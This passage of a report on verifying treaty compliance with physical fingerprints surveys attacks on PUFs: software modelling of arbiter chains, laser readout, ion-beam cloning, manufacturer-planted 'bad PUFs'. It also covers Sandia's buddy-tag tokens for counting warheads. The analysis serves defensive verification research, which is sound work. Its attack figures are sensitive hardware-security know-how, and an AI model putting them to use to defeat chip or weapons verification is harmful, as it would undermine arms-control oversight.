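If r is 98 per cent, eight chains give the same answer about 86 per cent of the time and 32 chains about 64 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An inspector can compensate by reading more bits, but each extra bit gives an attacker more data to learn from.

The unreliability also turned out to be useful to attackers in itself. A chain wavers when the two signals finish almost level, so a changeable answer reveals that Δ is close to zero. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues had suggested that attackers might exploit this. Becker, in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, did so in 2015 and found that it largely removed the benefit of adding chains. Any one wavering chain makes the combined answer waver, so an attacker can model the chains one at a time and treat the others as noise. Becker simulated chains of 128 stages:

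| Chains combined | Chip repeats its own answer | Challenge-response pairs used | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.6% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 90.8% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% |

The designs in the bottom rows are close to useless as fingerprints, and software can still imitate them. Making the chains steadier doesn't prevent imitation. When Becker reduced the noise until eight chains together repeated their answer 98.4 per cent of the time, the attack needed 2.5 million pairs instead of 300,000 but reached 96 per cent accuracy.

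Becker also attacked a commercial radio tag that its makers promoted for protecting medicines and luxury goods. The tag used one chain four times for each answer and combined the results. Becker's software trained on 1,024 answers, which took less than 200 milliseconds to collect, and learned to predict a tag's answers with 85.8 per cent accuracy. This was close to the 87.5 per cent rate at which the tags repeated their own answers. The attack worked on all ten tags tested. Becker then loaded the model onto a programmable card costing less than $25, and the seller's test software accepted the card as genuine.

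This is better evidence than a simulation, because the product's own checking software accepted the fake. But the tag was cheap and weakly designed, and Becker got the software from the company that sold the tags, which made the circuit much easier to work out. The host under a treaty would normally have this advantage too.

### The designs that followed

One of designers' two main replies to Becker was to take a majority vote inside the chip, which steadies its answers so that their variation reveals little. *Why Attackers Lose* (2017) shows that with enough votes, any number of chains can be combined without making the answers unstable, and argues that no attack then known could model the result in a reasonable time. However, *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes a way to model the individual chains even when the chip is perfectly reliable, if the attacker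 can choose the questions.

The other reply was the interpose PUF, which has two groups of chains. The first group's answer becomes an extra bit in the second group's challenge. According to *A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024), its designers wanted it to withstand Becker's kind of attack even with unlimited queries, and their analysis suggested that it would. But a neural network soon predicted several versions with at least 88 per cent success, according to work cited in *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives* (2020). *Systematically Evaluation of Challenge Obfuscated APUFs* (2022) reports that researchers have modelled versions with three and four chains in each group, and describes a later attack by Wisiol and colleagues that deals with the two groups separately.

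Larger versions are harder to predict. *A lightweight PUF-based authentication protocol* (2024) reports that a neural network trained on a million answers never reached 80 per cent accuracy on an interpose PUF with seven chains in each group, or on nine chains combined in the ordinary way. This was a modest test, because the network ran on a single processor core and had far fewer answers than the billions Becker thought an attacker could realistically collect.

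By 2026 this pattern had repeated often enough for Fei and colleagues to argue that failed attacks are poor evidence of security. They point out that attackers took two years to break the interpose PUF and four to break a varied feed-forward design from 2020. Existing attacks may fail on a new circuit only because nobody has adapted them to it. Good scores for uniqueness and randomness are also weak evidence, since several designs passed the standard tests before someone modelled them.

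*InterPUF*, published in January 2026, proposes a PUF for the interposer, the layer that connects several small chips in one package. In its test, a program trained on 8,000 simulated answers predicted new ones with 46.7 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, and the paper concludes that the design is resilient. The test used logistic regression, as did the attacks of 2010 and 2013. But those attacks worked on combined chains because the researchers had built the circuit's structure into the model, and they needed 12,000 simulated answers for four chains. The result rules out a simple attack with little data, but an attacker who knows the circuit and has a few years could mount a much stronger attack.

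Fei and colleagues want to replace such tests with a calculation. They simulate at least a million PUFs of a given design, group together those that give the same answers to the known challenges, and measure how often the members of each group agree on new ones. If they usually agree, an attacker can predict the answer, whatever learning method the attacker uses. The calculation allows designs to be compared fairly, and they apply it to the configurable tristate PUF, a recent design that nobody had yet broken.

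The method has two limits that matter for arms control. First, twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns, so hardly any two simulated chips will match on more than a few dozen known answers. Extending the calculation to an attacker who knows thousands of answers would require a different sampling method. Second, Fei and colleagues assume that the attacker never has physical access to the chip, but the host does.

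### A host that owns the chip

The host can query its own chips for as long as it likes. Becker's equipment collected more than 5,000 responses a second. At that rate, a host could collect over 150 billion from one chip in a year, about 80,000 times as many as Becker needed for 32 chains. It can also repeat each query, choose the most informative ones and hold the temperature steady.

A host also has plenty of time for the calculation. The hardest case that Rührmair's group solved in 2010, a variant with five chains of 128 stages, needed a million answers and the equivalent of 267 days on one processor core. That might deter a criminal, but a government could divide the work among a thousand cores and finish in hours.

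A host that still has the genuine chip could relay the inspector's questions to it instead of modelling it. But a software model needs no connection and can run in many places at once. Fifty undeclared chips could each carry a model of a different declared chip and answer as promptly as the genuine ones. Rührmair's group noted that such a model needs few enough circuits to fit into a counterfeit smartcard.

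The most direct defence is to limit how many responses the chip gives. Forden's proposed warhead circuit would stop working after 10,000 uses, half of them during manufacture. If each use produced one bit, the 5,000 bits from the remaining uses would be enough to predict a plain 64-stage arbiter PUF with about 99 per cent accuracy, so the limit would protect only a more complicated circuit. If each use produced 256 bits, as a reading of Becker's tags does, the host could collect 1.28 million bits, more than four times as many as Becker used against eight chains.

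Yu and Devadas favour letting the verifier control access to the chip's responses. The chip gives no new responses until the verifier's server has proved its identity, so having the chip is not enough to collect them. The chip also generates part of each challenge itself, which stops anyone from repeating a challenge to see whether the response changes. If an inspector took 256 bits a month for ten years, the host would see 30,720 bits, fewer than Rührmair's group needed for four chains on real chips. With eight or more chains, that would leave a comfortable margin against the attacks published so far.

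That makes the lock the most promising defence for a treaty, but it is part of a chip that the host owns and may have built. In Yu and Devadas's scheme, the manufacturer first reads each chain separately so that the server can build its own model of the chip, then permanently disables that mode. A host that runs the factory could keep those readings, and a few thousand answers from each chain would give it an accurate model before the inspector saw the chip. Anyone who stole the server's model could predict the chip's responses too. Yu and Devadas also acknowledge that nobody has established how many bits a given design can safely reveal, since theory shows that some designs are very hard to learn, but the practical limits are still based on the best known attacks.

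Another option is a controlled PUF, which puts the answers through a one-way hash, a calculation that is impractical to reverse, before they leave the chip, so an outsider has nothing useful to learn from. But a single wrong bit makes a hash useless, as it does a secret key, so the chip needs extra circuits to correct errors first, and these are hardly affordable on a tag that costs a few cents. Rührmair's group also warned that the protection fails if someone can tap the bits on their way to the hash, which they thought would be easier than measuring the delays. Becker cites an earlier attack in which the attacker changes the supply voltage and checks whether the hashed output changes.

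An AI processor can easily hold the extra circuits, but it can also hold ordinary cryptography and a secret key. Yu and Devadas present the strong PUF as a way to authenticate things that are too cheap to include cryptography. That reason doesn't apply to an expensive chip, and a designer who has already added error correction and a hash has built most of what is required for a key.

### Light that software could and could not predict

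A host with a fast reader could record all 24 billion responses of Pappu's token, but predicting them from a small sample has proved much harder than predicting the responses of an arbiter PUF. For *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues made three similar tokens and took 100,000 speckle images of each, moving the laser across a grid of points at a fixed angle. None of the learning methods they tried worked. When they used one to predict single bits of the images, it was wrong about half the time.

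They had physical reasons to expect this. As many as 10¹¹ small regions of the token could affect the image, compared with 65 weights in an arbiter PUF. They also found that the beam spreads through the token as a cone, so distant challenges light up largely separate regions. An image from one corner therefore reveals little about another. Still, this was one group's attempt with the methods of the early 2010s. The second reason should remain valid longer than the first as learning methods improve, because no method can infer what is in a region that the light in its training images barely reached.

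The same group then built a version with no moving parts that could fit inside a device. A fixed laser shone through a small liquid-crystal screen onto a similar token, and a fixed camera recorded the result. The screen had 225 blocks, each of which could be clear or dark, which gave 2²²⁵ challenges, far more than Pappu's token had.

This version was easy to predict. Light from different blocks adds up inside the token, and the brightness that the camera records at one pixel is the square of the total:

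I = |T₁b₁ + T₂b₂ + … + T₂₂₅b₂₂₅|²

Here bⱼ is 1 if block j is clear and 0 if it is dark, and Tⱼ describes how the token carries light from that block to the pixel. Multiplying out the square gives one fixed number for each block and one for each pair of blocks, 25,425 in all. An attacker who knows these numbers can calculate the pixel's brightness for any challenge using only addition. Rührmair and colleagues recorded the images for 53,701 challenges, about twice the number of unknowns. Recording them would take about half an hour at 30 milliseconds per challenge, the time they allowed for the screen to settle. The predicted images differed from the real ones by an average of 1.23 per cent per pixel, while two real images for the same challenge differed by 0.80 per cent.

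The attack needs the raw images and a material that responds linearly to light. The group suggested using nonlinear materials but had not found a suitable one. Processing the images inside a protected device would also help, but the security would then depend on that protection, as it does for a hashed circuit.

The comparison shows that the number of challenges is a poor measure of security. The integrated device has an astronomical number of them, but they all light the same token in ways that combine simply. The free-standing token has far fewer, but each new beam position lights material that the attacker has not yet seen.

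### When the inspector looks at the object

None of this modelling helps a host if the inspector measures the structure directly with a trusted instrument. The host would then need an object that produces the expected speckle pattern, and even a perfect prediction of the pattern does not supply one.

Standing next to a chip does not protect an inspector in the same way, because the chip might contain an ordinary pseudo-random number generator whose starting value the manufacturer knows. Its responses would look random, differ from those of every other chip and repeat perfectly, so it would score better than a genuine PUF on the usual tests.

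*Optical PUFs Reloaded* proposes guarding optical tokens against this kind of substitution by printing a few signed responses beside the token as a barcode, much as in Rührmair's banknote example. Rührmair and colleagues consider the full speckle pattern too complex for a fake device to imitate, though they did not try to build one. They saw no comparable check for electronic PUFs, because a user cannot tell what is behind a digital interface.

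## Reading and copying chip fingerprints in the laboratory, 2011 to 2026

A memory fingerprint that supplies a secret key stays inside the chip, so an attacker cannot train software on its answers and must read the bits from the silicon itself. Designers expected this to be hard. *An Attack on PUF-based Session Key Exchange and a Hardware Countermeasure* states that the advantage of weak PUFs is that they "may be harder to read out invasively" than ordinary permanent memory. Since 2011, several laboratories have tested that expectation, mostly on chips made with old production processes.

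According to Rührmair, Schlichtmann and Burleson (2014), in *Special Session*, Merli and colleagues used a side-channel attack in 2011 on the circuit that corrects errors in the fingerprint before it becomes a key. Such an attack works out secrets from the power a chip uses or the electromagnetic waves it gives off. The earliest attacks, including this one, did not target the memory.

### A second chip with the same fingerprint

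In 2013 Helfmeier and three colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin altered a chip so that its memory started up with the same pattern as another chip's. *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), a presentation by the same four people, describes two stages. They first read the target chip's start-up values, then modified transistors in the second chip with a focused ion beam, which semiconductor laboratories use to cut and repair circuits. The altered memory still worked normally. According to Rührmair and colleagues, the method lets an attacker set the start-up values to any pattern.

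The group needed physical access to both chips, opened from the back, and the equipment and staff of a failure-analysis laboratory. The number of cells to change gives a rough idea of the effort per copy. The 128-bit key in the earlier example uses ten blocks of 255 cells and tolerates at most 59 wrong cells in each. In an unaltered second chip, about 127 cells in each block, or half, would be wrong. A forger would have to change roughly 70 cells per block, or 700 in all, plus some more to allow for ordinary noise.

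A host would rarely need to make a physical copy, because it can calculate the key from the bits it read from the first chip. A copy would help only against an inspector who opened the chip to look at the memory, and that inspector might well find the cuts. The clone disproved a claim about manufacturing, but reading the bits is more useful to a cheat.

### Reading the bits with light

Layers of metal wiring cover the front of a modern chip, but silicon is transparent to infrared light, so laboratories examine the chip from the back. Nedospasov and colleagues used a laser to warm transistors in the ATmega328P, a small microcontroller, and measured the tiny changes in current that resulted. The changes depend on which transistors are switched on, so a scan of the memory produces an image of its ones and zeros. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit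 and colleagues, shows a similar image from another microcontroller, made in a 180-nanometre process, from which they could recover the whole fingerprint.

Helfmeier and colleagues reported that an attacker can remove as much as 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing its fingerprint. Armknecht and colleagues had found no experiments supporting the assumption that tampering would noticeably alter an ordinary circuit's fingerprint, and this result is direct evidence against that assumption for memory. The explanation is that manufacturers want a fingerprint that survives heat and changes in voltage, and a fingerprint that robust will also survive an attacker's preparations. Error correction makes tampering even harder to detect, since a code that can correct 59 wrong bits in 255 will also correct many errors caused by damage.

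Light can also reveal the delays inside a strong PUF. A transistor occasionally emits a photon when it switches. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues timed these photons at the end of each track to measure the delays inside an arbiter PUF with a resolution of about 6 picoseconds. They estimated that the equipment could be assembled for about €30,000. Their test circuit had eight stages on a programmable chip from a 180-nanometre process. For one challenge, they predicted a lead of 195 picoseconds by adding up delays from earlier measurements, then measured 199.

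The method needs two timings for each stage and two more for reference, so a 64-stage circuit would take 130. Each timing took 12.5 seconds, which makes about 27 minutes. Nine chains combined by exclusive-or would take about four hours, because the attacker can measure each chain separately. The attacker also never needs to see a response, so hashing the responses does not stop the attack. These are serious advantages over machine learning, but the demonstration was small. Tajik and colleagues left out the arbiter and inferred each response from the delays, so they did not check their predictions against the responses of a complete PUF.

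They also had to repeat every challenge 50 million times to collect enough photons. In Yu and Devadas's design, the chip generates part of each challenge itself and locks out everyone but the verifier, so a host would have to defeat the lock before it could repeat a challenge that many times.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that characterising a PUF is currently infeasible because the techniques are not advanced enough. That may be true of the smallest modern circuits, but as a general statement it is hard to reconcile with the delay measurements made ten years earlier. The paper sensibly recommends developing better techniques, because without them nobody will know the physical limits of a PUF's security.

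A key is also exposed while the chip is using it, because it then sits in registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, used a laser to photograph the state of all the registers in a circuit at one moment. Their target was an FPGA made in a 60-nanometre process, running a cipher protected by masking, which splits each secret bit into several random shares. Someone who sees only some of the shares learns nothing about the bit. Designers had relied on attackers being able to watch only a few points at once, since the most advanced commercial station for probing chips with needles has eight needles, but the laser could observe all the shares at once.

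Krachenfels and colleagues recovered the complete key, whether or not they knew where the registers were. They attacked a cipher, not a PUF, but a key made from a PUF is also held in registers. Tajik's book *On the Physical Security of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2019) covers PUFs on programmable chips directly. Tajik found that an attacker can use optical methods to predict, manipulate or read the secrets of these PUFs without affecting how the PUFs behave.

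The values must stay still during a snapshot, so the attacker has to stop the chip's clock or find data that the chip has not cleared. Recent work has focused on this step. *NonSense* (2026), a study of anti-tamper sensors in FPGAs, describes a new class of attack that freezes the chip by stopping its clock and then reads the secrets with a laser or microwaves. *Chypnosis* (2025) covers attacks on a chip's static state that rely on lowering its supply voltage. A designer might add sensors that detect such interference and erase the key, but Helfmeier and colleagues warned that an invasive attacker could easily defeat separate sensors.

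The usual alternative to a weak PUF is a key in permanent memory, which laboratories can also read. The security company IOActive (2025) extracted data from the one-time-programmable memory of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, and estimated that an attacker with ion-beam equipment could do so in days. A PUF at least has no readable key while the power is off, so the attacker has to keep the chip working. Rührmair concluded that an SRAM PUF mainly gives a medium level of security to hardware that would otherwise have nowhere to keep a key. That seems fair, but a treaty with a hostile state needs stronger security.

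### What the work would cost a host

Defenders of PUFs reply that every chip has its own secret, so a laboratory that extracts one must start again with the next chip. Pay-television cards, by contrast, often share a single key, and anyone who extracts it can decode the signal everywhere. If each PUF chip takes three days on an instrument, fifty chips would keep one instrument busy for five months, which would not stop a state. Ten thousand chips would take 82 years on one instrument, or a year on 82 of them, which supports Ansari's argument that invasive work does not scale. Optical timing of a simple arbiter PUF would be much faster. Measuring 10,000 chips this way would take about six months of continuous work, not counting the time to prepare and align each chip.

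Some methods leave more evidence than others. Cutting circuits with an ion beam does permanent damage. Thinning the silicon leaves a mark that an inspector could see after opening the package, but the mark doesn't show in the fingerprint itself. Optical reading may leave much less evidence, because infrared light can pass through unthinned silicon. Tajik and colleagues needed to thin one sample to learn the layout, but their photon detector could then work on other chips of the same type without thinning them. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so lifting off the metal lid gives access to the back of the chip. A reflective particle tag across the joint between the lid and the package would give an inspector a better chance of noticing that the lid had been lifted.

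Newer production processes are probably the defenders' best argument. A microscope cannot separate details much closer together than

R = 0.61λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For a 1,064-nanometre laser and the best lenses for this work, with an NA of about 3, R is roughly 200 nanometres. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) gives this limit and notes that researchers had nevertheless read key values from a 28-nanometre FPGA. The name of a process is not the size of a register, which is many times larger than the smallest features. But the paper expects the method to struggle with irregular logic in the newest processes, where designers can pack the sensitive gates closely together. A whole memory cell can now be smaller than the laser's spot, so the signals from neighbouring cells would blur into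 one another.

None of the experiments on PUFs described here therefore shows that a laboratory could read the fingerprint of a leading AI processor. They also don't show that it would be impossible, since university groups choose cheap and convenient chips, and a state could buy better equipment or keep its results secret. The *nanoEBeam* project, funded by the German Research Foundation from 2020 to 2025, aimed to use electron beams for attacks that had "seemed out of reach for nanoscale electronics". Electrons can resolve much finer detail than infrared light. Processors built from several small chips in one package are not obviously safer. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that studies of physical attacks on language-model hardware have so far used conventional chips, but considers future attacks on these multi-chip systems equally realistic.

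### Making the package part of the fingerprint

Because tampering leaves an SRAM fingerprint unchanged, Helfmeier and colleagues recommended tying the fingerprint to something that an attacker must damage to get in. A physical read-out would then alter the fingerprint, they wrote, and an attacker would be limited to less invasive methods. The coating PUF, which Tuyls and colleagues proposed in 2006, already used this approach. The chip builds its key from measurements of its random coating, so it cannot rebuild the key once someone has made a hole in the coating.

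That limit matters less than it did in 2006, because several of the attacks above are among the less invasive ones. A coating on the front does not block a laser that comes in through the back. *Backside Security Shield* (2022), a patent from the European Patent Office, describes placing metal on the back of the chip and joining it to the front with conductors that run through the silicon. The chip derives its fingerprint from random variation in the shield's resistance, capacitance and connections. An attacker would have to go through the metal to reach the transistors, which would change the fingerprint. The patent abstract describes the principle but no test against laboratory attacks.

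The same idea works for a whole circuit board. *Chypnosis* cites B-TREPID, a batteryless tamper-resistant envelope with a PUF that Immler, Obermaier and colleagues published in 2018. In a capacitive enclosure, a foil containing fine electrodes surrounds the electronics. Small manufacturing differences give each foil different capacitances, from which the device inside derives a key. Drilling through the foil breaks or shifts some electrodes. A conventional alarm needs a battery to detect tampering while the equipment is switched off, but this device doesn't, because it has no key to steal until it powers up and measures an intact foil.

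For a treaty, an enclosure could make transfer as well as reading harder, since the board, the processor and the foil would have to stay together. But an AI processor gives off hundreds of watts, so the foil would need openings or another path for the heat. Technicians also could not replace a failed part without destroying the identity of the whole board.

Choosing how sensitive the foil or coating should be is also difficult. If it tolerates all the changes that ten years of heating might cause, it may also tolerate a very small hole. If it tolerates almost no change, ageing will erase genuine keys and cause the false alarms that worried Fetter and Garwin. Short tests that drill into new samples cannot settle this, so designers would need to age the samples before attacking them.

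Both kinds of protection are designed for an attacker who starts outside an honestly made device. A host that applies the coating itself can measure it and record the key before the inspector arrives.

### A maker who builds in the answers

Rührmair and van Dijk named this danger the "bad PUF" in 2013. In a shorter account, van Dijk and Rührmair, in *Protocol Attacks on Advanced PUF Protocols and Countermeasures*, define it as hardware that looks like a proper PUF from outside but has secret properties that allow cheating. The simplest kind replaces the PUF with the pseudo-random generator already mentioned, so that each response is

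r = g(s, c)

Here c is the challenge, s is a short secret number that only the manufacturer knows, and g is a pseudo-random function, whose output nobody without s can distinguish from random numbers.

Repeated readings of a real memory differ in a few per cent of their bits, and a manufacturer could easily imitate this by adding artificial noise to the fake. It could make some bits less stable than others and have more of them change when the chip warms up. An inspector therefore could not rely on perfectly consistent readings to reveal the fake.

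Van Dijk and Rührmair describe two more kinds. One contains a genuine PUF but secretly records every challenge, then outputs the list when someone enters a special code. There are so many possible codes that nobody would find the right one by accident. The other transmits challenges or responses to an accomplice, immediately or later.

They developed the model for elaborate cryptographic protocols between two parties that do not trust each other, and thought key storage and simple identification seemed less affected. In ordinary identification, the party that relies on the PUF usually makes it or chooses who does. A bank, for example, issues its own cards and has no reason to sabotage them. But when a state under suspicion manufactures its own processors, it also makes the PUFs that are supposed to identify them. A bad PUF is then among the easiest ways to cheat. The factory gives each undeclared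 processor the same s as a declared one, so the two answer every challenge alike.

With a weak PUF, a factory can obtain a chip's keys without making a fake chip. Rührmair describes a scheme for protecting FPGA designs in which the manufacturer reads the start-up values at the factory and then permanently disables outside access to those cells. The scheme assumes that everyone fully trusts the manufacturer. A host could follow the same steps but keep a copy of the values. Its chips would be physically genuine, so even a perfect examination of the silicon would not reveal that the host had the keys.

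Van Dijk and Rührmair argue that opening the hardware to check for a bad PUF would destroy the PUF, is beyond an average user, and might still miss a circuit the manufacturer had disguised. A treaty inspector is better placed than a bank customer, because an inspector can have a laboratory and can choose some chips to destroy. Suppose that 50 of a host's 10,000 declared chips contain bad PUFs. Opening 100 at random would give about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to destroy about 580, and twice as many if the laboratory recognised only half the bad PUFs it examined.

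The host's manufacturing methods might make the inspector's job easier. To give 50 chips a different circuit, the host would need a separate set of masks, which is very expensive in a modern process. It could instead build the hidden circuit into all 10,000 chips and activate it in only 50, but then the inspector might discover the scheme by opening any one of them. Destroying random samples therefore helps deter fake circuits, but it does not help against a factory that secretly records genuine fingerprints.

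If a trusted authority published a few correct responses for each chip, users still could not detect a bad PUF, because it gives the same responses every time and would match its own entry in the list. Nor would the list reveal a recorder that someone had added to a genuine PUF. Van Dijk and Rührmair therefore called for "certifiable" PUFs, which a user could check for honest manufacture and later tampering without contacting an authority. They knew of no design that achieved this. They also noticed that an efficient way to certify honest hardware would undermine the case for PUFs, because the same method could protect a module containing an ordinary secret key.

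They also proposed an "erasable" PUF, for cases where a cheat gets access to the device after an honest user has finished with it. The user could destroy individual responses and leave the others intact. This is possible with a grid of diodes, where each crossing holds its own value, but not with an arbiter PUF, where each delay contributes to a great many responses. Rührmair (2016) recounts in *On the Formal Foundations of PUFs and Related Primitives* that an earlier project made suitable diodes and showed that a high enough voltage could erase them. The grid takes up a lot of space, and erasure would not help if the host had already recorded the responses.

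The inspector's side could make the PUF instead, or the treaty partners could make it together, as Forden proposed for warheads. The host would then worry about a foreign circuit in its processors, as a military worries about a foreign tag on its missiles. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* describes designs that put security functions on a separate small chip in the package, which the partners might build together without sharing the processor's design. But the paper warns that untrusted manufacture can compromise that chip too, and that the chip can monitor only part of the activity in the rest of the package. The host could also move a separate chip to another processor, which it could not do with a circuit built into the processor's own silicon.

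### Tags and PUFs compared

The hematite tag and the ultrasonic tag are here read with the inspector's own instrument, while the two kinds of PUF are electronic circuits that report their own bits:

| | Copying | Transfer | Emulation | Trust in the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hematite tag | Nobody has published a method for copying the pattern, though Livermore defeated the first version in some way | Difficult, because the resin crumbles when peeled | Needs an object that returns the right light under each lamp | Little, because the flakes settle at random whoever mixes them |
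| Ultrasonic tag | No published attempt | Difficult, because the host must cut out part of the item and fit it into another | Needs a material or device that returns the right echoes | Little, because the maker cannot choose the grain pattern |
| Weak PUF | Done in 2013 with an ion beam | Easy if the PUF is on a separate chip | Easy for anyone who has read the bits | Complete |
| Strong PUF | No physical copy needed if software can predict the answers | Easy if the PUF is on a separate chip | Software can imitate many designs, and a laboratory can measure the delays | Complete |

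The older tags come out better in every column, but the evidence for tags and chips is not equally strong. Researchers all over the world can buy a chip, attack its PUF and publish the result. By Rührmair's count, the two papers that founded the field had collected around 800 citations, and one design conference in 2014 had eleven papers on PUFs. A handful of American laboratories attacked the treaty tags, and much of their work remains secret. Some of the tags' apparent advantage in copying and emulation may only reflect how few people have tried to attack them. Their advantage in the last column does not depend on the number of attackers, because an inspector with a trusted instrument can measure resin or metal directly, without relying on a response from the host's circuits.

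## Inspection without touching the item: buddy tags and radio fingerprints, 1990s to 2020s

A resin tag or an ultrasound reading requires the host to let a foreign inspector work on the weapon itself, and a host with no plan to cheat may still refuse. Jordan (1991), working at Sandia, explained why in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*. Inspectors would need access to a major part of each missile, which is difficult when the missile sits in a silo or a climate-controlled canister. The host might also worry that the tag could interfere with the missile or help an enemy aim at it. And because a tag identifies the same missile at every visit, an inspector who sees one at a base in spring and at a repair depot in autumn learns something about how the host moves its missiles and how reliable they are. A better fingerprint strengthens this objection because the inspector can be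 surer that it is the same missile.

Hosts are even more protective of warheads. The Pantex team would have needed a full nuclear safety study before putting ultrasound gel on a live weapon. A detailed measurement can also reveal the design. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, note, for example, that neutron images of uranium shells could reveal an object's shape and how strongly it blocks neutrons. They add that even a host with complete access to an inspector's electronics cannot rule out a hidden malicious circuit. This reverses the roles in the bad PUF problem, because the inspector supplies the hardware and the host has to trust it.

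### One token for each permitted weapon

Sandia's answer was the buddy tag, a token that stays near a weapon without being attached to it. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, a later paper on the tag's motion sensor, dates the idea to the late 1980s. Sandia partly developed it in the early 1990s for missiles, and in the mid-2010s Sandia and Princeton University revived it for warheads. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, describe the procedure:

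1. The inspecting country issues one token for each weapon the host declares. The host keeps a token near each weapon, and whenever a weapon goes to another site, a token goes with it.
2. The inspector announces a visit to one site at short notice. From then on, no weapon or token may enter or leave.
3. The host switches the tokens on, and each one monitors whether anyone moves it.
4. The inspectors arrive, check that every token is genuine, unopened and unmoved, and count them.
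5. They then count the weapons by eye, without approaching them. If there are more weapons than tokens, the host has broken the treaty.

Any token can stand for any weapon, so the inspectors cannot track a particular warhead. Fetter and Garwin had required that moving a tag from one weapon to another be detectable, and the buddy tag deliberately drops that requirement. In Jordan's version, the host could even keep all the tokens in a shielded store, to allay fears that they might help an enemy find the weapons.

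In slides from 2016 with the same title, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues imagine a host that declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tokens, so at least one site must be short of tokens. If both are short, any visit exposes the fraud. The host would do better to keep all ten extra warheads at one site, where a randomly chosen visit has a 50 per cent chance of finding them. With 50 sites that chance falls to 2 per cent, and the inspectors would need 35 random visits to have an even chance of finding them.

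Some critics asked what the tokens add to a simple declaration. If the host must declare in advance how many warheads are at each site, an inspector can check the count against the declaration without tokens. DeLand and colleagues reply that a matching count at one site gives no direct evidence about the total, whereas a token shows that the weapon belongs to the permitted stock. This reply is weak if the host declares every site at once, because the inspector can then add up the numbers. Their better reply is that tokens could work even if the host refuses to disclose how its warheads are distributed, and a military that worries about attack has good reason to refuse.

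The tokens also don't stop the host from removing surplus weapons before the inspectors arrive. Preventing this requires satellites or monitors at the gates. Such monitoring was manageable for missiles, but it is harder for warheads, which fit in a van and can be kept in many more rooms. DeLand and colleagues call this monitoring essential but left it outside their project.

### Detecting a moved token

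Without a motion sensor, a host that was short of tokens at one site could rush some in from another as soon as the inspector called. Tokens in the early design ran continuously. DeLand and colleagues adopted a suggestion from Jordan, who reviewed their work, to leave the tokens off between inspections. This saves power and avoids recording anything about normal operations, but it gives the host some time to move tokens before the sensors start. If the host has 30 minutes to switch the tokens on, a truck at 80 km/h could bring them from 40 km away.

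Jordan's sensor used three accelerometers at right angles to one another. The software integrated each signal twice, kept only changes between about 0.01 and 1 cycle per second, and combined the three results into one number. An alarm sounded if that number passed a threshold. Jordan reported that the sensor could detect an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity and still ignore ordinary disturbances. A 27-tonne lorry driving over a speed bump 1.2 metres away and a locomotive passing 3.7 metres away at 72 km/h both produced clearly smaller signals than that acceleration did.

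According to Jordan, not even a state could move a token so gently. That is plausible, because the shaking and swaying of any real vehicle would expose the host. A tilt of only 0.0006 degrees adds ten millionths of gravity to a horizontal sensor's reading, so the host would have to keep the token almost perfectly level for the whole journey. The low acceleration alone would not prevent the move. A vehicle that sped up at ten millionths of gravity for twelve hours and slowed down at the same rate for another twelve would travel about 180 km, and the software would discard such a steady push because it changes too slowly.

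DeLand and colleagues set a different requirement. Their tag had to raise an alarm if someone moved it more than a metre and stay quiet if it moved less than 0.75 metres, limits they call somewhat arbitrary. An accelerometer is poorly suited to measuring distance over a whole day, because small errors build up. If the reading is wrong by a constant amount a, the calculated position is wrong by

½at²

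after time t. The sensor in their prototype had a smallest step of about two millionths of gravity. A constant error of that size would add up to a metre in just over five minutes and to about 73 km in a day. This helps explain why their reviewers advised them to return to a limit on acceleration, and why Jordan had stressed that the original sensor did not try to work out how far a token had moved.

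The reviewers also saw that a host might deceive the sensor by moving the token a little, turning it round, and moving it again in the same direction, so that the two movements cancel out in the sensor's own frame of reference. A sensor that also measures rotation, as the prototype's did, can prevent this. One reviewer suggested a cheap GPS receiver instead, since it would be accurate enough to show that a token had not come from a site many kilometres away. However, GPS signals do not reach into a bunker, and a host could broadcast false ones.

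The prototype combined this sensor with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in a welded aluminium box. A green light meant the token had stayed still for the required period, perhaps 24 or 48 hours, and a red light meant it had moved. The batteries lasted for more than 24 hours, so the host would have to recharge or replace them to reach the goal of a ten-year life. The team tested the software against industrial noise, but Glaser described these tests as initial in slides released in 2021. The team still needed to test slower vibrations and find the smallest movement the tag could detect. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes a later version with a low-noise accelerometer free of export controls, which its developers tested extensively indoors and outdoors.

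The published work therefore supports the sensor's basic principle better than it supports the complete tag. DeLand and colleagues listed a vulnerability analysis as the last of their next steps, after further design work and an exercise with several tags. Cost is a smaller obstacle than they suggest. In the 2016 slides, the sensor is priced at $8,600, and the box cost about as much. At those prices, tokens for 1,550 warheads would cost about $27 million, slightly less than the United States spent developing tags for START.

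### The token still needs a fingerprint

A host that can copy tokens can hide extra warheads without moving any tokens between sites. Suppose it copies ten tokens from site A and puts the copies beside the ten extra warheads at site B. An inspector who visits one site at a time never sees a copy and its original together, so the count looks right at both. Copying defeats the buddy tag at least as completely as it defeats a tag glued to a missile.

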